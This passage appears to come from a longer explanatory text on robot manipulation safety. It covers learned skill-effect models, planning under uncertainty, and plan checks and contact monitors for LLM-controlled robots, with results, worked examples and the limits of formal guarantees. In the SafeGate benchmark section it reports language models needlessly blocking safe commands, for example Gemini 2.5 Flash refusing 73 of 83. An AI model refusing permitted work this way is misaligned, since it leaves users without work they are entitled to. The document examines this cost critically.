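The three models that can represent separate outcomes did better on every skill. One test shows why. Grasping a hammer near its head lifts it, but grasping the end of the handle leaves it on the table. For a grasp near the head, the deterministic model wrongly predicted that the hammer would stay on the table. The Gaussian model predicted that it would be in mid-air between the table and the gripper. The mixture and flow-matching models gave some probability to each real outcome.

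The scores are less impressive when compared with a simple baseline that always gives 50% to each of the two valid classes, which would score about 0.5. On placing, all five models did worse than this baseline, partly because they gave probability to tilted positions in which no object could rest.

The group also measured calibration, meaning whether the predicted spread matched the variation in the results. The mixture and tokenisation models were overconfident about rotation under every condition. But good calibration did not guarantee useful predictions. When Kim and colleagues added a training objective to the mixture model for horizontal pushes, its calibration error for position fell from 0.215 to 0.037, but its Brier score worsened from 0.49 to 0.85. Its predictions had become wide enough to cover the results, but no more useful for distinguishing one result from another.

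### From predictions to plans

The planner proposes many versions of a skill and predicts several outcomes for each. It scores each version by how far those outcomes fall from the goal, then proposes new versions similar to the best. After the last round, it returns the version with the best score. A plan succeeds if the object ends within 5 cm and 20 degrees of its target and rests on the correct side.

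In simulation, only flow matching significantly outperformed the deterministic model on all four skills. Even so, the best planned pushes succeeded only about 44% of the time. Kim and colleagues had taken the goals from earlier pushes, and replaying those pushes succeeded in 80% of horizontal cases and 84% of vertical ones, so there were good pushes that the planner did not find. In 5% to 8% of the replays, the object came to rest on a different side than it had the first time.

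The success rates for placing cover only the 92% of episodes in which the grasp lifted the object. Picking and then placing an object would therefore have a lower success rate.

A rough estimate of uncertainty sometimes helped the planner more than an accurate single prediction. On picking, the Gaussian model had a worse Brier score than the deterministic model but produced better plans. Because the planner averages the cost over many predicted outcomes, it avoids actions with widely spread results, even when the model predicts those results inaccurately.

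The next test used two chains of two pushes and two chains that combined a push, a pick and a placement. The planner chose all the actions in advance, and the robot carried them out open-loop. Flow matching had the highest success rate on all four chains at nearly every position tolerance. Compared with the deterministic model, the mixture model did better on three of the four chains and the Gaussian model did worse on three.

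The hardest chain was to push an object, then pick it up and place it. The planner had to choose the grasp from the predicted result of the push, so a small prediction error could make the gripper miss. A model that predicts several possible outcomes helps because the planner can prefer a push that leaves the object graspable in all of them.

Kim and colleagues tested each model on a real robot with 15 tasks per skill, using three pairs of start and goal positions for each of five objects. The deterministic model predicted success for 12 of its 15 chosen picks, but only 7 lifted the object. The other four models lifted it about twice as often. When success also required the correct final pose, the deterministic model succeeded on 3 of 15 picks, tokenisation on 4, Gaussian on 7, and mixture and flow matching on 8 each. Success rates for pushing and placing were low for every model. The group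 also tried the hardest chain once with each model. Only flow matching reached the goal, but a single run is weak evidence of reliability.

### How planning selects optimistic errors

As with the candidate pushes for the box, a planner that keeps the best-looking option tends to expect too much, even when the model is right on average. Suppose a robot can choose among 100 grasps, each with a true success rate of 60%. The model's errors are random, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and are as often too low as too high. The planner picks the grasp with the highest prediction:

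| Grasps compared | Typical prediction for the chosen grasp | True success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 75% | 60% |
| 100 | 85% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 60% |

If all the grasps are equally good, searching harder raises the predicted success rate without improving the grasp. In practice, some grasps are better than others, so the search does help. If the true rates also vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best-looking grasp out of 100 has a predicted success rate of about 95% and a true rate of about 78%. The true rate is 18 points higher than a random choice would give, but the prediction is still 17 points too high.

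Selection of this kind could explain part of the gap between 12 predicted and 7 actual picks. Errors in the camera's estimate of object position and differences between the simulator and the real robot could also contribute. To separate these causes, a team would have to compare predictions with results for both randomly chosen picks and those the planner selected.

Predicting a distribution does not remove the problem, because the planner can then favour actions whose predicted spread is too narrow. A longer chain makes it worse because the planner has more combinations to search. A safety check that uses the planner's own model has the same errors, so it will tend to miss the planner's mistakes. A second model is a better check if it makes different errors, which is less likely when both models learned from the same simulator.

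### What these models leave out

The simulation gave each object a fixed mass and friction, so the predicted spread leaves out uncertainty about either, even though a small increase in friction can make the wooden box topple instead of slide. Kim and colleagues suggest randomising both properties in the training data (domain randomisation), but this would widen the predictions only across the range of values the developers chose.

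The models also predict the motion of only one object. Their training scenes contained a target object and a table, so the models can predict that the box will turn, but not that it will push the jar off the edge. Extending them to several objects is harder than adding a second output, because the box and the jar can collide and change each other's motion.

### Planning backwards from the goal

A planner can work backwards from the goal instead of predicting forwards from the start. Lozano-Perez and colleagues did this for assembly. Their planner first finds the *preimage* of the goal, the region from which a given motion is guaranteed to end in the goal despite errors up to a stated size. That region becomes the target for the preceding motion. The planner repeats this until the region contains every state in which the robot might start.

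Suppose a fingertip has to stop inside a zone 4 mm wide, and its actual travel can differ from the command by 5%. A 20 mm move can be off by 1 mm, so the fingertip has to start within 1 mm of the ideal point. A 40 mm move can be off by 2 mm, so it has to start exactly at the ideal point. Any longer move could miss the zone, even from that point. If there is a wall at the goal, however, the robot can move until it senses the wall, which enlarges the preimage to include any starting point within reach.

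The guarantee depends on the error limits and the shapes of the parts. *Rethinking synthesis of fine-motion strategies*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories, challenged the idea that such plans need fine geometric detail. It cited work on insertion and grasping in which motions guided by force needed only a rough description of the shapes.

Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek developed a related method, *sequential composition*, for feedback controllers, using a robot that batted a ball with a paddle. Each controller has a region of states from which it reliably reaches its goal. If that goal lies inside the next controller's region, the robot can safely switch from one to the other. If a disturbance knocks the ball off course, the robot switches to a controller whose region contains the ball's new state.

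The same idea could connect the push and the pick. Suppose a free push leaves the box within 2 cm of its target, but the gripper can tolerate an error of only 1 cm. The robot could add a skill that pushes the box against a fixed ledge. If this skill works from anywhere within 3 cm of the target and leaves the box within 3 mm of a known position, the chain fits together:

| Skill | Largest starting error it accepts | Largest error it leaves |
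|---|---|---|
| Free push | – | 2 cm |
| Push against ledge | 3 cm | 3 mm |
| Pick | 1 cm | – |

The ledge acts as a funnel, like the trays and jaws that orient parts without sensors. The regions have to match in every variable that affects the next skill, including the angle of the box and its distance from the jar. Someone also has to establish each region by proof or testing, and the statistical uncertainty of any tests carries over to the chain.

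### Plans that branch on contact

Páll and Brock (2026) write in *Motion Generation With Environmental Constraints* that preimages become impractical to compute for arms with many joints. Their planners search forwards instead, but still use contact to reduce uncertainty. A planner represents the arm's uncertain position as 20 possible positions and simulates a noisy motion from each. The arm can move through free space, move until it touches something, or slide along a surface. Touching a wall removes the uncertainty about the arm's distance from it.

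A *conformant* planner produces one fixed sequence that has to work from all 20 positions. A *contingent* planner produces a plan that can branch. If some simulated motions end with the left finger touching a surface and others with the right, the planner puts them in separate groups and finds a continuation for each. Each group covers a smaller range of positions than all 20 together. The planner also saves time by connecting new branches to parts of the plan it has already solved.

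Páll and Brock tested three conformant and three contingent planners in simulation, on a seven-joint arm that had to put its tip into a recess in a wall. They ran each planner 20 times at each of several levels of motion uncertainty, with a limit of 50 minutes per run. All six did worse as uncertainty increased. At the highest level, only contingent planners found any solutions, even partial ones. A partial solution handles some of the possible contacts but has no way to reach the goal after the others.

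A real arm with a soft hand then used a branching plan to find a box by touch. The hand had to stop centred in front of the box, and two of its fingers detected contact through changes in their internal air pressure. The experimenters moved the box by up to 6 cm to either side and ran the plan four times at each position. The plan worked reliably for shifts of up to 4 cm. At 6 cm to the right, it reduced the error to about 3 cm, and at 6 cm to the left it began to fail. Finding a plan took about 17 minutes, too long for a robot that has to respond to a person moving nearby.

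The planners assume an accurate map of the surroundings and perfect detection of contact. In the simulated tests, the arm's position was uncertain and the wall stayed still, so the results do not show how well the method would handle a box that can slide or fall. Movable objects would create more branches, because each contact could change both what the robot knows and where the object is.

A robot can do some tasks without predicting each object's motion. Páll and Brock had a robot slide its open hand along the bottom of a bin into a pile of apples, tennis balls or other items, then close its fingers when the force rose or the hand had passed through the pile. The pile tended to roll an object into the hand. Moving four items took an average of 6.3 attempts, but missing an apple does little harm, so the robot can try again.

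Other systems check the result after every skill. In *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition*, a network outputs motor commands and its confidence that symbols such as *holding(box)* will become true. A standard planner uses those symbols to choose the next skill. With the paper's example threshold of 0.5, a symbol counts as true whether the network's confidence is 51% or 99%. Each check also relies on the network's prediction of the next state, although it makes a new prediction after every camera image. The hidden tilt would still cause a failure unless the developers had included a symbol for it.

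Kim and colleagues suggest using a skill-effect model to prepare a separate plan for each likely outcome. If the box turns during the push, the robot could look again and choose a different grasp. If the box knocks the jar off the table, no later plan can undo the damage, so the planner has to predict that outcome before the push starts.

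## What trials of plan checks and contact monitors show

A safety check meant to stop the robot from knocking over the jar can examine the instruction, the planner's proposed list of skills, a simulation of the motion, or the scene just before the gripper closes. Later checks can use more information about the contact but leave less time to act on it. Developers have tested checks at all four stages, but few of the published counts come from trials in which a real robot touched a real object.

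### Checking the instruction

Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, describe SafeGate, which examines a command before a language model turns it into robot code. It has six stages:

1. *Hazard analysis.* A language model looks for hazards in the command, the scene and the user's profile. For each of these it considers physical, psychological and operational hazards, as well as dangers that the finished task would leave behind.
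2. *Binding.* The software matches each hazard to a template with conditions that would prevent it. Obi and colleagues wrote the first templates, drawing on ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots.
3. *Decision.* Fixed rules authorise the command, reject it or defer it. An order to throw a knife at someone leads to rejection. An order to fetch a bottle with unknown contents leads to a question for the user.
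4. *Contract.* The software combines the templates' conditions into a contract. Some conditions must hold throughout the task, some must hold before a particular action, and others halt the robot.
5. *Plan verification.* The software works through the plan on paper, one action at a time, and tests each resulting state against the contract. It uses Z3, a logic solver that determines whether a set of conditions can all be true together.
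6. *Monitoring.* While the robot works, the software tests the contract before and after each action and halts the robot if a condition fails.

For the wooden box, the first three stages could detect that the task moves a 1 kg object near a person, or that a glass jar stands beside the box. They could not predict whether the push will topple the box, because the planner has not yet chosen where to push.

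The benchmark tested only these three stages. Of its 230 commands, 100 were unsafe, 83 were safe, and 47 were ambiguous. The comparison included two general language models with safety prompts and two earlier checks, SELP and RoboGuard, which rely on explicit constraints.

| System | Unsafe commands authorised, out of 100 | Safe commands blocked, out of 83 |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 40 |
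| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 73 |
| SELP | 26 | 12 |
| RoboGuard | 39 | 21 |

No misses in 100 is consistent with a miss rate of up to 3%, by the calculation used earlier for clean test records. That bound applies only to commands like those in the benchmark. The benchmark is synthetic and comes from the same group as the templates. The table also leaves out the ambiguous commands, for which the right response was to ask for more information. SafeGate asked in 28% of these cases and GPT-4o in 91%. Obi and colleagues say that SafeGate authorised the ambiguous commands it could resolve by reasoning.

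SafeGate was also tested on 30 scenes in AI2-THOR, a simulated home. Some hazards came from a combination of harmless things, others from missing information or from the state in which the task would leave the room. SafeGate blocked all 30, and none of its plans ran. RoboGuard authorised 28. But every scene was hazardous, so a system that refused all commands would also have scored 30 out of 30.

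The real-robot trials covered the later stages, including the contract and the monitor. Obi and colleagues call the results favourable but give no counts, so the trials provide no error rate for the logic solver or the monitor. They also report no contact measurements.

### Checking the symbolic plan

SafeGate's plan verifier tracks where the robot and the objects are, what the gripper holds, how close people are, and whether objects are hot, sharp or sealed, so it could reject a plan that puts the box on top of a vase or carries it too close to the person. It does not track friction, force or the tilt of the box in the gripper.

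Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, used *temporal logic*, which expresses rules about the order and timing of events, to test how safely language models plan household tasks. Two of their example rules are:

G(OvenOn → F OvenOff)

G(OvenOn → ¬Nearby(Oven, KitchenPaper))

G means "always", F means "eventually" and ¬ means "not". The first rule requires the robot to turn the oven off at some point after turning it on. The second forbids kitchen paper near the oven while it is on.

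SENTINEL has three levels. First, a language model translates safety rules from English into logic, and software tests whether each translation means the same as the correct formula. Next, the model writes plans for VirtualHome, a simulated household, and the software checks them against the rules. Finally, AI2-THOR simulates the actions for a set of household tasks. The software combines several runs of a task into a tree and checks every branch.

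The table shows results for the four models tested at all three levels. For the plans and simulated runs, the models received the safety rules in logical form.

| Model | Rules translated correctly | Safe plans | Safe simulated runs | Simulated runs both safe and successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.4% | 73.9% | 10.3% | 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 91.2% | 5.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 86.5% | 6.2% | 2.9% |
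| DeepSeek V3.1 | 84.5% | 96.5% | 15.4% | 3.5% |

The share of runs that were safe was much smaller than the share of plans that were safe, but this difference does not measure what happens when the robot carries out a plan that has passed, because the simulated runs used different tasks. Zhan and colleagues had selected those tasks for their physical hazards. The programs that moved the simulated robot also had no safety mechanisms of their own. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may translate and plan better.

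A plan check is limited mainly by the information in the plan, so a better language model would not remove this limit. The software can confirm the first oven rule by finding a later step that turns the oven off, but it cannot confirm the second because the plan contains no distances. The simulated runs exposed violations of this kind, such as a lighted candle close to toilet paper. Zhan and colleagues say that rules about force would need a more detailed physics simulation. None of their tests involved real contact.

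The tree also contains only the runs the software has simulated. Zhan and colleagues ran each task five times. If a push topples the box 2% of the time, then in about 90% of cases the box will stay upright in all five runs, and the rule "the box stays upright on every branch" will pass.

### Errors in the effect descriptions

A plan verifier can make no logical mistakes and still approve a push that topples the box. Suppose a developer describes the push skill like this:

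- *Precondition:* the box is upright on the table, and the gap is empty.
- *Effect:* the box is upright in the gap.

The safety rule requires the box to stay upright. The verifier starts with an upright box, applies the push's described effect and gets another upright box. It approves the push at 4 cm, 9.5 cm and 20 cm because the description is the same for all three. If 2 pushes in 100 topple the box, the verifier misses both. These errors build up over a plan, as failures do over a chain of skills.

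A faster or more powerful solver would give the same answer. The developer has to change the description, for example by adding the 4 cm limit on contact height as a precondition. The developer could also list both possible effects, "upright in the gap" and "lying on the table", but the verifier would then reject every push, including the safe ones, because one of the listed effects breaks the rule.

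Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of safety in robotic manipulation, describe another way for a plan to pass without being safe. A rule of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. A developer might write

G(Tilted(box) → ¬Release(box))

to stop the gripper from releasing a tilted box. If no sensor measures the tilt, the software may never set *Tilted(box)* to true, and the rule passes every time. The survey also gives the example of a cabinet door that looks accessible in the robot's map but is jammed from the inside.

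### Checking the motion in simulation

A simulation can test the distances and angles that a symbolic plan leaves out. *Trust the PRoC3S* (Curtis, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) introduced PRoC3S, which combines a language model with this kind of test. The model writes a program that leaves some numbers open. For the shelf, the program might call *place(box, shelf, x, y)* without fixing *x* and *y*. Other software then tries values for them and, according to an MIT summary, simulates each step of the plan. It looks for values that keep the arm within its joint limits and reach, avoid collisions and meet other physical constraints. If it finds none after a set number of samples, it sends the main causes of failure back to the language model, which rewrites the program.

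Curtis and colleagues tested PRoC3S on drawing shapes, arranging and stacking blocks, and packing or stacking household objects. On the crowded table, a check like the one in PRoC3S could reject a motion in which the arm hits the jar, or a placement that leaves the box hanging over the edge of the shelf. It could also simulate the push, but whether the simulated box topples would depend on the friction value and contact model.

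Sampling can cause the software to reject a task the robot could do. If a tenth of the permitted positions on the shelf are free and within reach, and the software tries 20 positions at random, it has a 12% chance of finding none that work.

Accepting an unsafe motion can be a more dangerous error than rejecting a safe one, because the software keeps searching until a motion passes. Suppose only 1 candidate motion in 100 is safe, and the check accepts every safe motion but also 2% of the unsafe ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, it will accept 100 safe motions and about 198 unsafe ones. The first motion to pass therefore has about a two-in-three chance of being unsafe, even though the check rejects 98% of unsafe candidates.

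Simulated contact can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to the plan. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a false contact that accelerated a can from 0.2 to 22 m/s in one time step while the robot wasn't touching it. Simulated forces can be unrealistic too. The safety monitor in *Alpha* (2026), a test system for robots controlled by language models, counts a collision as violent only above 3,000 newtons, because ordinary simulated grasps already produced 2,000 to 2,600. The placing skill's 10-newton limit would therefore be useless in that simulator.

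### Simulating many possible boxes

A single simulation assumes one mass and one friction coefficient, but a household robot rarely knows the true values. Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues (2025), in *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty*, check an action against many possible values. To save time, they simulate the whole action once, using their best guess of the mass and friction. They then pick the moments when the action comes closest to failing and recalculate a single time step at each one for every combination of mass and friction.

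Each calculation gives a score from 0 to 1. For a grip, the score at one contact point is

*g* = tangential force / (μ × normal force)

A score of 1 means the object is about to slip. If two fingers hold the 1 kg wooden box from the sides, each pressing with 20 newtons, each finger carries 4.9 newtons of the weight. If μ is 0.5, friction can hold up to 10 newtons per finger, so the score is 0.49. If μ is 0.3, the score rises to 0.82, and below about 0.25 the box slips. A second score measures how close the motors are to their torque limits, and the filter uses the higher of the two. It averages the result over all the combinations, giving more weight to the more likely ones, and accepts the action if the average is below 0.75 at every selected moment.

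Johansson and colleagues tried this on two simulated arms passing a box from one to the other, with 2,304 combinations of mass and friction.

| Risk at the selected moment | Average score, wide range of values | Average score, narrower range |
|---|---|---|
| Box slips in the grip | 0.733 | 0.319 |
| Motors reach their limit | 0.781 | 0.367 |

With the wide range, the motor score was above 0.75, so the filter rejected the action. A real robot could then have learned more about the box by probing it carefully, for example with a small lift. Johansson and colleagues imitated such a probe by entering a narrower range of values, and the filter accepted the action. The new range also lowered the box's expected weight by a fifth and raised its expected friction from 0.5 to 0.8, so some of the improvement came from assuming an easier box rather than from knowing more about it.

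The study included no trials on a real robot, so it shows how the filter reaches a decision but not how often the decision is right. The average score is also a weak measure of risk. If the box slips, scoring 1, for 20% of the possible combinations of values and scores 0.5 for the rest, the average is 0.6 and the filter accepts the action. Because scores range from 0 to 1, the probability of reaching the slip limit cannot exceed the average. A pass therefore guarantees only that this probability is below 75% at the selected moment, even if the simulator and the assumed range are correct. The actual probability may be much lower. The share of combinations that slip would be more useful to a safety check than the average.

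Johansson and colleagues also point out that if the real box differs greatly from the best guess, the arm will reach the critical moment in a different state from the simulated one. They add that the filter has no safe alternative to offer when it rejects an action. They set the grip score to zero while a gripper is first taking hold of the box and while both grippers hold it, because some slipping is normal then. The filter could therefore flag a heavy or smooth box that may slip while the arm carries it, but not one that the gripper will twist while closing. To cover the push, a developer would need another score, such as the push height divided by the critical height for tipping.

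### The half second before a grasp

ContactGuard, the monitor by Zheng and colleagues, needs no friction coefficient because it learns from camera images what failed grasps look like. It works alongside a policy that plans its motion in short blocks. When the next block includes a command to close the gripper, the monitor takes these steps:

1. Half a second before the gripper closes, it converts the images from three cameras into a list of 384 numbers.
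2. A learned forward model predicts how these numbers will change over the next second if the robot carries out the planned motion. The prediction ends half a second after the gripper closes.
3. A simple classifier turns the predicted numbers into a failure score.
4. If the score is above a threshold, the robot stops before touching the object.

The calculation takes about 22 milliseconds, so it does not delay the robot. The forward model learned from recordings without success or failure labels. The classifier needed labels, so the group collected about 250 labelled attempts for each kind of grasp.

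A trial of the monitor used a real two-armed robot, with 50 new attempts at each of four grasps. When the monitor signaled a stop, the robot paused for five seconds and then continued, so the researchers could see whether the grasp would have failed.

| Object | Failed grasps caught | Good grasps stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Cup | 22 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
| Box | 22 of 22 | 7 of 28 |
| Pencil | 19 of 22 | 3 of 28 |
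| Towel | 19 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Total | 82 of 94 (87%) | 13 of 106 (12%) |

A simpler classifier that received the current images and the planned motion, without a predicted future, caught 66 of the 94 failures and stopped 20 good grasps. Zheng and colleagues also replaced the planned motion in successful attempts with one from a failed attempt, leaving the images unchanged. The failure score rose in 64% to 94% of cases, depending on the object, so the monitor responds to the planned motion as well as the scene.

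The score is more useful for ranking grasps than as a probability. The group chose a threshold for each object from separate data, and the thresholds ranged from 0.022 for the box to 0.613 for the towel. If the scores were calibrated probabilities, the threshold that balances the two kinds of error should vary less between sets with similar numbers of failures.

On the crowded table, ContactGuard might stop the gripper from closing off-centre on the wooden box. It would not check the push, because the push includes no command to close the gripper. It also predicts only the result of the next block of motion, so it would not predict that a slightly tilted grasp would lead to a fall from the shelf several seconds later. The labels record only whether the grasp worked, so a grasp that lifts the box but cracks it could count as a success. After stopping, the robot needs another program to decide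 what to do.

### How little of the evidence covers contact

SafeGate's published counts are of commands, and those from SENTINEL and the friction filter come from simulation. ContactGuard's 200 attempts involved real contact, but only from a gripper closing on four kinds of object.

Kim, Park and colleagues found a similar pattern in research published up to April 2026. They report a shortage of safety benchmarks for manipulation and weak formal support for long tasks with a lot of contact. They also warn against using evidence about one stage to support a claim about another, since a verified plan doesn't guarantee safe contact. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* adds that detailed recordings of failures and near misses during contact are scarce. A team can train a monitor by letting a robot fumble a cup 100 times, but it can't collect examples of a box falling on someone that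 way.

### Missed hazards and needless refusals

ContactGuard's test set contained many more failures than a useful robot should produce, since 94 of the 200 grasps failed. Suppose instead that a robot makes 1,000 grasps, of which 20 would fail, and the monitor's error rates stay the same:

| | Monitor stops the robot | Monitor lets it continue |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp would fail | 17 | 3 |
| Grasp would succeed | 120 | 860 |

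The failure rate among the grasps that go ahead drops from 2% to about 0.3%, but seven out of eight stops are needless. Whether the monitor is worth using depends on how much harm a failed grasp does. If the robot drops a pencil and can pick it up again, the failure is no worse than a needless stop, and the monitor creates more trouble than it prevents. The monitor is well worth using if a failure breaks a glass jar and does as much harm as 100 needless stops.

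The threshold should therefore depend on what could go wrong. Zheng and colleagues chose theirs to maximise the share of failures caught minus the share of good grasps stopped. That criterion leaves out how rare failures are and how much damage they do. A lower threshold would catch more failed towel grasps but also stop more good ones.

Refusing to act can also cause harm. Before the pick, the robot can stop and leave the box on the table, but once the arm is holding the box above someone's hands, it has to keep its grip and find a safe place to put the box down. *CSymPlan* (2026) describes a planning system with formal safety checks and reports safe stops separately from successes and accidents. Of 30 trials on a real arm, 27 succeeded and three ended in a safe stop, with no observed safety violations. With so few trials, the true violation rate could still be as high as 9.5%.

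Two independent checks with ContactGuard's overall error rates would together miss about 1.6% of failures and stop 23% of good grasps. If both depend on the same wrong estimate of the box's position, the second may catch few extra failures while still stopping more good grasps.

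## What guarantees about physical outcomes assume

Even if a robot succeeds in every trial, it may still fail later. A mathematical guarantee can cover untested cases, but only while its assumptions hold, and contact between objects makes many of those assumptions harder to satisfy.

### Computing every state the robot could enter

*Reachability analysis* replaces the single predicted state with a set. Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025), in *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, write a robot's motion as

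next state = f(state, command) + w

where *f* is the robot's response to a command and *w* is a disturbance. A designer sets limits on *w* and on the starting state. The *reachable set* at each step contains every state the robot could be in by then, given any start and any disturbances within those limits. The check accepts a plan only if none of these sets contains an unsafe state.

For example, suppose a gripper is moving towards the glass jar at about 0.5 m/s and receives a command to stop. It travels a distance of

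speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

The designer knows each quantity only to within a range:

| | Shortest stop | Longest stop |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.48 m/s | 0.52 m/s |
| Delay before braking | 0.05 s | 0.10 s |
| Deceleration | 2.5 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² |
| Distance travelled | 7.0 cm | 12.0 cm |

If the starting position is also uncertain by 0.5 cm either way, the gripper can stop anywhere from 6.5 to 12.5 cm ahead. The check accepts the motion if the jar is 15 cm away and rejects it if the jar is 12 cm away. With mid-range values, the gripper would stop after 9.3 cm, so the check rejects many motions that would have ended safely.

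For more complicated robots, software usually computes a set somewhat larger than the true one. This makes the check more cautious but keeps the guarantee. The guarantee fails if the set is too small, for example because worn brakes have reduced the deceleration to 1.5 m/s².

### A language model with a reachability check

Hafez and colleagues put such a check between a language model and a wheeled robot. GPT-4o received the robot's position, distance readings and goal, and proposed the next few speeds and turns. The software then computed the reachable sets. If one overlapped an obstacle, the software adjusted the commands in small steps to move the set clear of it. If the software could not find safe commands in time, the robot returned to its previous safe plan, which ended in a full stop.

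The proof works one planning cycle at a time. The robot starts in a safe state and can stay there by braking. In each later cycle, it either adopts a new plan that has passed the check or keeps one that passed earlier, so it always has a safe way to stop.

The group had no exact equations for their robots. They recorded 600 steps of motion in an empty space, built the sets from the recordings, and widened them to allow for noise and for motions that fell between the recorded ones. In simulation, a TurtleBot3, a small two-wheeled robot, had no collisions in six combinations of obstacle count and planning distance. The check took 0.04 to 0.22 seconds. The robot could pass within 10 cm of obstacles, whereas a filter that looked only one step ahead needed to keep it 50 cm away and still failed to prevent some collisions. A small real car also reached its goal without hitting the boxes in its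 way, while a motion-capture system tracked its position.

The guarantee assumes that the obstacles stay still, that the robot senses all of them immediately, and that the recorded limits on its behaviour still apply. It also assumes that the robot can brake and then remain safe indefinitely. The braking assumption is reasonable for a wheeled robot on a level floor, but an arm that brakes while carrying the wooden box may lose its grip, and one that stops halfway through a push may leave the box falling.

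### What contact does to the set

In these tests, any contact with an obstacle counted as a failure, so the model never had to predict what happens after contact. A robot that pushes or grasps does have to predict this, which makes the method's smoothness assumption a problem. Hafez and colleagues assume that changing the state or command by some amount changes the next state by at most L times as much, where L is a fixed number called the *Lipschitz constant*.

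Contact can make L very large, as the thrown weight from the tests of learned models shows. A change of 0.01 m/s in its starting speed determined whether, one second later, it was resting on the floor or falling at 5.9 m/s. If that second is one time step, L must be at least 590. The method widens each set by L × δ/2 in either direction, where δ is the largest distance from any possible case to the nearest recorded one. If δ is 0.01 m/s, the set grows by almost 3 m/s each way, enough to cover the whole difference between resting and falling. If rigid bodies stop instantly on impact, no finite L is large enough.

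Contact can also split the reachable set. Suppose the arm pushes the wooden box at a height of 9.5 cm, give or take 6 mm, and the box tips over if pushed above 10 cm. The set then contains an upright box in the gap and a box lying on its side. The software in this study represents sets with shapes that have no gaps or hollows. Any such shape that contains both results must also contain a box leaning at every angle in between. Keeping the two results in separate sets avoids this, but if every contact has two possible results, ten contacts can produce 1,024 sets. The number of possibilities grows similarly in set-valued impact models when several surfaces collide.

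Even an exact set may be too large to be useful. A toppled box can reach 30 cm beyond its far bottom edge, so if the jar stands 20 cm from that edge, the check has to reject the push no matter how unlikely the box is to topple.

Choosing contacts carefully can keep the set small. A fixed wall stops the box at a known distance, and the 4 cm limit on push height leaves sliding as the only motion in the set.

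### Turning past errors into a margin

Sometimes nobody can give a firm limit on the error. *Conformal prediction* calculates a margin from past errors, and works with any forward model, however poor. To find a margin that should cover the next error 95% of the time, a team could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the forward model, so that it cannot change during the test.
2. Make 99 pushes and record the distance between the predicted and actual stopping points.
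3. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
4. Use the 95th smallest as the margin. If it is 12 mm, predict that the box will stop within 12 mm of the calculated point.

This works because of where the next push's error can rank. Adding it to the list makes 100 errors, and if the new push is no different in kind from the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It falls within the margin whenever it is among the 95 smallest, so the probability is 95%. The argument doesn't assume that errors follow a bell curve or that the physics is known.

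For *n* trials and an allowed miss rate α, the margin is the error in position

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

If *k* is larger than *n*, the data cannot support a finite margin. A 95% target therefore needs at least 19 trials and a 99.9% target at least 999. A clean test record also needs many trials to support a strong claim about rare failures.

The 95% is an average over possible sets of calibration trials and over kinds of push. The margin from a particular set of 99 trials may therefore cover more or less than 95% of later pushes, and about one set in 20 produces a margin that covers fewer than 91%. Coverage can also vary between kinds of push. If nine pushes in ten are steady and always stay within the margin, while the tenth is unsteady and stays within it only half the time, overall coverage is still 95%, even though an unsteady push has a 50% chance of exceeding the margin.

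### When the planner changes the cases

The derivation assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that reordering the 100 pushes would not change the probability of the results. Random pushes made under the same conditions satisfy this, but pushes chosen by a planner may not, even if the robot, box and table stay the same.

Suppose 5% of random pushes use an unsteady contact point, and only these have prediction errors larger than the margin. Suppose the model also predicts unusually good outcomes for them. A planner that compares 20 random candidates will then choose an unsteady push whenever the set contains one, which happens 64% of the time. Coverage falls from 95% to 36%.

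The team could calibrate on pushes that the planner has chosen. But the planner may choose different pushes once it uses the new margin, and the calibration data would then no longer match its choices. The team therefore has to freeze the planner and its margin before collecting the final set of trials.

A safety check can cause the same problem by rejecting plans. Suppose 50 of 1,000 plans exceed the margin, so the margin is correct for 95% of them. If the check accepts only 300 plans and those include all 50, one in six accepted plans exceeds the margin.

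### Calibrating across contact modes

*Particle-Based Conformal Prediction for Contact-Aware Uncertainty Calibration in Stratified Configuration Spaces* (Marques, Popov and Berenson, 2026) presents CaPTURe, a method that handles the differences between free motion and contact by using a separate margin for each. CaPTURe also accounts for how contact changes the shape of the uncertainty. For example, a marble rolling freely on a board could end up anywhere in a small area. If it is against a wall, its possible positions lie along a line, and in a corner only one position remains.

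CaPTURe starts from an approximate model that produces several possible next positions, called *particles* (16 for the marble). In each calibration trial, the error is the distance from the marble's actual next position to the eighth-nearest particle. CaPTURe uses part of the data to train a decision tree that groups trials by starting state, command and resulting type of contact. It uses the rest to set a margin for each group, with the same ranking argument as before.

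The type of contact that will result is unknown during planning, so CaPTURe combines the positions within each type's margin into one region, which excludes positions inside walls.

Marques and colleagues tested it in two simulated tasks. In one, a controller tilted a board to guide a marble through a maze with pits. In the other, a robot arm inserted a peg 7.986 mm wide into a 9 mm hole. In both tasks, the planner's model was deliberately inaccurate. For example, the simulated arm moved 1.5 times as far as the model predicted, before random disturbances were added.

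The target was 90% coverage. The table compares CaPTURe with a version that used one margin for everything and a version that grouped trials by state and command but not by the resulting contact.

| Task and resulting contact | One margin | Grouped without contact | CaPTURe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marble, all cases | 90.0% | 90.1% | 90.2% |
| Marble, free | 76.4% | 83.7% | 90.0% |
| Marble, against a wall | 96.4% | 93.1% | 90.2% |
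| Marble, in a corner | 99.0% | 94.8% | 90.6% |
| Peg, all cases | 89.9% | 91.1% | 90.4% |
| Peg, free | 83.1% | 84.9% | 91.0% |
| Peg, touching at a point | 96.7% | 97.3% | 90.1% |
| Peg, touching along an edge | 93.1% | 94.5% | 90.3% |

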